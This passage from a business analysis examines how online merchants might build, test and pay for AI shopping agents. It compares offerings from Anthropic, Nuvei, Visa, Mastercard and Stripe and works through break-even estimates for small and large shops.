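| Product and stock data | Shows what the shop sells, at what price, and what it can deliver | Made by the merchant, often with bought software |
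| Access to orders and returns | Lets the agent track deliveries and start returns | Made, by connecting systems the merchant already has |
| Permission and spending rules | Limit what the agent may buy | Made by the merchant, sometimes enforced by rented software |
| Payment | Charges the card | Rented from a payment company |
| Fraud checks | Tell a customer's agent from a thief's | Rented, often along with payment |
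| Records for disputes | Preserve the request, the approval and the order | Made from the merchant's logs, plus the payment company's |
| Testing | Catches mistakes before customers do | Made, because it depends on the shop's own rules |

Product search is a useful precedent. Chain Store Age reports a survey in which 49% of retailers that sell to consumers relied on other companies' search systems, 23% used off-the-shelf packages and 27% built their own. If retailers treat agents the same way, only about a quarter will build their own.

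Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, describe the structure of agents that run on Anthropic's Claude models. When a shopper asks for a waterproof jacket, the model queries the shop's existing search system and, based on the results, responds with a question, shows some jackets or checks the stock. The merchant doesn't need a second search engine or stock system for the agent.

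Ordinary code enforces the safety rules, because a model may fail to follow an instruction. The basket accepts only product numbers that the shop's server supplied during the conversation, so the agent can't order a jacket it has made up. Before each purchase, the code should also check that the new total would stay within the customer's limit. If a customer allows €100 a month and has already spent €60, code that checked only the next order would let through another €90.

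In this design, the model fills the basket but can't charge a card. The shopper presses a button to place the order. A merchant that wants its agent to buy a jacket overnight has to replace the button with a rule for when the shopper's earlier instruction is enough to authorise the purchase. It then needs mandates, tokenised credentials and a payment company that can handle them.

Fraud checks also need to allow for software that orders much faster than a person and may buy from several merchants in quick succession. Merchants can recognise approved agents with the tools in Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, but they still have to decide whether a particular order looks suspicious.

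Shazal and Koen recommend testing the agent on 50 to 100 cases for each type of task, so a shop whose agent handles searches, refills, orders and returns would need 200 to 400. Each case starts from a prepared conversation and basket, and testers check the outcome. For every order the agent should refuse, testers need a similar one it should accept, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would pass.

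Shazal and Koen advise against measuring an agent's performance with simulated shoppers, the method Visa used in its benchmark. Conversations with simulated shoppers vary so much that a merchant needs many of them to notice a change in performance. But a prepared conversation may not show whether the agent would have found out about the family's games console by itself, so a television shop would need both kinds of test.

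They also recommend measuring the cost per completed task. Suppose one model costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs 8 cents and succeeds nine times in ten. The first costs 10 cents per success and the second about 9 cents, so the second is cheaper even before counting the customers who gave up.

Merchants can now start from code that Anthropic released on 2 September 2026 for what it calls a shopping agent, and adapt it for their own sites. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* explains that the code connects to the shop's catalogue, basket and order history but leaves payment to the merchant. Wix, whose software runs many small shops' websites, said its engineers had an agent taking requests within 15 minutes.

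A working demonstration needs a lot more work before a shop can rely on it during busy periods such as December. According to Anthropic's *Claude for commerce*, the company doesn't maintain the code or promise any level of service for it, so a merchant that builds on it needs someone to fix the agent when it breaks.

### How ready merchants are

Most merchants seem to lack the structured data that AI agents need. Visa reports that 15% have it, based on a March 2026 survey that PYMNTS Intelligence carried out for Visa of 1,185 retail merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Structured data puts each fact in a labelled field, such as "waterproof: yes", instead of leaving it in a paragraph or a photograph.

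Visa also describes the 15% as merchants whose catalogues agents can discover. A shop might block outside agents from its excellent data and still run a good agent of its own, so the figure may overstate how many merchants are unready for a merchant agent. Visa sells tools to merchants that want to catch up.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts Commerce Agent Blueprint With Visa and Mastercard* cites research with Worldpay in which 43% of retailers were piloting autonomous shopping tools. If that survey and Visa's covered the same merchants, at least 28% of them would be running pilots without the structured data.

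EMARKETER's *Cautious shoppers show retailers how best to use AI assistants* reports an IBM survey from the third quarter of 2025 of 200 retailers and brands, 31% of which offered purchasing agents. The most common reason organisations gave for not going ahead with AI tools was difficulty integrating their data, which 54% cited.

Large merchants have money for this. In a survey of more than 600 leaders of large online retailers, nearly half planned to spend at least $1 million on agentic commerce within a year, according to EcomCrew's *E-Commerce Retailers Are Betting Big on Agentic Commerce, Study Finds*. Logicbroker, which sells e-commerce software, published the survey in March 2026. Worldpay, IBM and Logicbroker all benefit if merchants believe their competitors are ahead.

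In an August account of Nuvei's advisory board meeting, its chief revenue officer wrote that the merchants' biggest sources of friction, "well ahead of anything to do with AI", were accurate reporting, settlement timing and reconciling payments from different providers. Nuvei estimates that a business processing $10 million a month can lose up to $144,000 a year to hidden fees and reconciliation gaps. Recovering that money might be a better first project than an agent.

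### Why Moos would start with pet food

Moos advises merchants to start with refills and back-in-stock orders, where mistakes do little harm. These tasks also require less judgement than choosing a television, because the customer has already picked the product.

The agent needs only the product, the interval, the delivery address and the maximum price. Ordinary software can then check the date, the stock and the price. A language model is useful mainly at the start, to turn a request such as "the usual food every four weeks, unless it goes over €50" into those settings, which the customer can check.

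A back-in-stock order works much the same way, except that new stock triggers it instead of a date. In Nuvei's August webinar, Moos imagined a shop sending a WhatsApp message that a product was back in stock and offering to buy it for the customer. Moos also suggested an agent that watches for a discount.

The agent still needs some judgement, because a manufacturer might shrink a bag of dog food from 12 kg to 10 kg without changing the price, or replace the recipe that the dog likes. The agent should stop and ask the customer when the product changes, but it can detect the change only if the shop has updated its data. A wrong stock count could also make it charge a customer for a jacket that the shop can't send.

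Moos's approach is sensible, but the first results may be modest. Many shops already offer subscriptions and stock alerts, so an agent that does the same jobs may not add many sales. A year of correct pet food orders would show that the payments, limits and records work, but it would give the merchant little evidence of whether its agent can recommend a television.

### What Nuvei sells

Nuvei's product for agent payments, Nuvei Agentic, has two main parts. The Protocol Compatibility Layer is a single connection that accepts requests in several agent protocols and turns them into payments Nuvei can process. Know Your Agent applies the idea behind banks' "know your customer" checks to software. According to Nuvei's *How well do you know your agent?* (2026), such checks must establish whether the agent is what it claims to be and whom it acts for. They also cover which amounts, categories,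 dates and merchants the customer authorised, and what evidence would hold up in a dispute.

Nuvei also plans to keep a registry of agents and score their reputations. In July, it said it aimed to make a first release available in the second half of 2026. That release would cover both parts, along with certification with Visa and Mastercard and a sandbox where developers can try the system without real money. In an explainer published after the July test, Nuvei still described itself as "building" the system and "certifying" against the networks' tools. There was no public sign of a launch by early December, although Nuvei may have given some customers early access.

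Nuvei earns money from payments and is preparing a product for merchants that follow Sinha's advice. But much of that product would be more useful to merchants that follow the rival advice and accept many outside agents, because they need translation between protocols and a reputation score. A shop that runs its own agent has little need for either, since it knows which agent is paying and can choose one protocol. It would mainly want the mandate checks and the records.

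PYMNTS says that Sinha wants merchants to build their own agents, but Nuvei wrote in its April article on Instant Checkout that "none of this should be built by merchants alone". Nuvei's commercial interest also helps to explain this apparent contradiction. The April article was about payments, and Nuvei wanted a payment partner to decide which agents to trust, check mandates and connect to the card networks while merchants concentrated on their catalogues, prices, deliveries and customer service.

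A merchant can follow both pieces of advice if it controls the agent's brand, rules and data but rents the payment system, as most online shops already do. Building an agent need not mean writing all the code, since Nuvei itself developed an agent for the payment test.

By renting, a merchant that built an agent to avoid depending on ChatGPT could come to depend on Nuvei instead. Nuvei thinks payment companies should operate the layer that verifies agents and routes their payments, and it wrote in its June article on Know Your Agent, "Whoever operates that layer operates agentic commerce." Depending on Nuvei is probably less risky than depending on ChatGPT, because a merchant can change its acquirer without losing its customers. The merchant should still keep its own copies of the mandates and spending rules so that it can take them to another provider.

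### What Visa, Mastercard and Stripe offer

Visa, Nuvei's partner in the payment test, is also a competitor. EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man* describes a Visa product that connects merchants to several agent protocols and card networks through one hub, much as Nuvei's compatibility layer is supposed to do. EMARKETER expects companies to compete to control this gateway, but thinks large volumes of agent purchases are still years away. Visa already has a sandbox where developers can try tools for recording consent, setting spending limits and managing mandates.

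Mastercard comes closest to selling what Sinha recommends. Its *Prepare your ecommerce platform for the AI shopping era* describes an assistant that carries the merchant's brand, searches its catalogue, manages the basket and helps with checkout. A second product, Agent Connect, makes the merchant's catalogue available to outside agents. Mastercard promises both through a single integration, which would make the choice between running an agent and serving outside ones less important. But it describes some payment features, including tokenised credentials, as still to come.

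Mastercard (2026) named Fiserv, Global Payments, Nexi and Worldline among the companies that planned to use its merchant tools. All four compete with Nuvei to process merchants' payments, and they could offer a shopping agent without developing one.

Stripe's offer is strongest for outside agents, which it supports through ACP and its payment tokens. Other companies also build on its payment system. PYMNTS's *Constructor Teams With Stripe to Debut Agentic Checkout Tool* (2026) reports that Constructor, which helps retailers' customers find products, introduced a Stripe-based checkout tool for agents.

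A merchant can also rent a finished agent from a software company. Salesforce says its Shopper Agent for merchants' own sites is generally available, whereas Nuvei was still preparing its payment layer.

### Whether the agent would pay for itself

An agent breaks even when the yearly profit from the orders it adds equals its yearly cost. The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how the answer depends on size.

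Both shops earn a $12 margin on each $60 order. Of their visitors, 2% place an order and 8% talk to the agent, about the same share as in Tannenbaum's trial. With 250,000 visitors a year, the small shop has 5,000 orders and 20,000 agent conversations. The large shop has a thousand times as many of each. A shop that builds its own agent pays the AI company 10 cents per conversation.

| | Small shop, own build | Small shop, flat fee | Large shop, own build |
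|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly online sales before the agent | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300 million |
| Staff and software | $30,000 | $3,000 | $1 million |
| AI model fees | $2,000 | Included | $2 million |
| Total yearly cost | $32,000 | $3,000 | $3 million |
| Added orders needed to break even | 2,667 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Increase in orders needed | 53% | 5% | 5% |

If the agent raised orders by 10%, the large shop would gain $3 million after costs. The small shop would lose $26,000 if it built its own agent but gain $3,000 if it paid the flat fee. A small merchant would therefore do better to wait for a cheap agent from the company that runs its online shop, unless it can build one for far less than $30,000 a year.

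The large shop could lose money too. An increase of 3% would bring in $1.8 million, leaving it $1.2 million short. Some of the retail platform's experiments with generative AI produced no detectable rise in sales.

Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation as one option. To cover that fee, one conversation in six would have to produce an order the shop would not otherwise have received, whatever the shop's size. If the shop sold $600 sofas with a $120 margin, one in 60 would be enough. Per-conversation pricing therefore suits expensive goods much better than pet food.

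These examples assume that the agent sends shoppers to the shop's existing checkout. Letting it pay would cost more, though Nuvei's July announcement gives no price. Only orders that the ordinary checkout would have lost would justify the extra cost, such as an order for a jacket that sells out while the customer is asleep. If agent payments cost the small shop another $1,200 a year, it would need 100 such orders to cover that. It could estimate how many it would get by counting the customers who respond to a back-in-stock alert after the product has sold out again.
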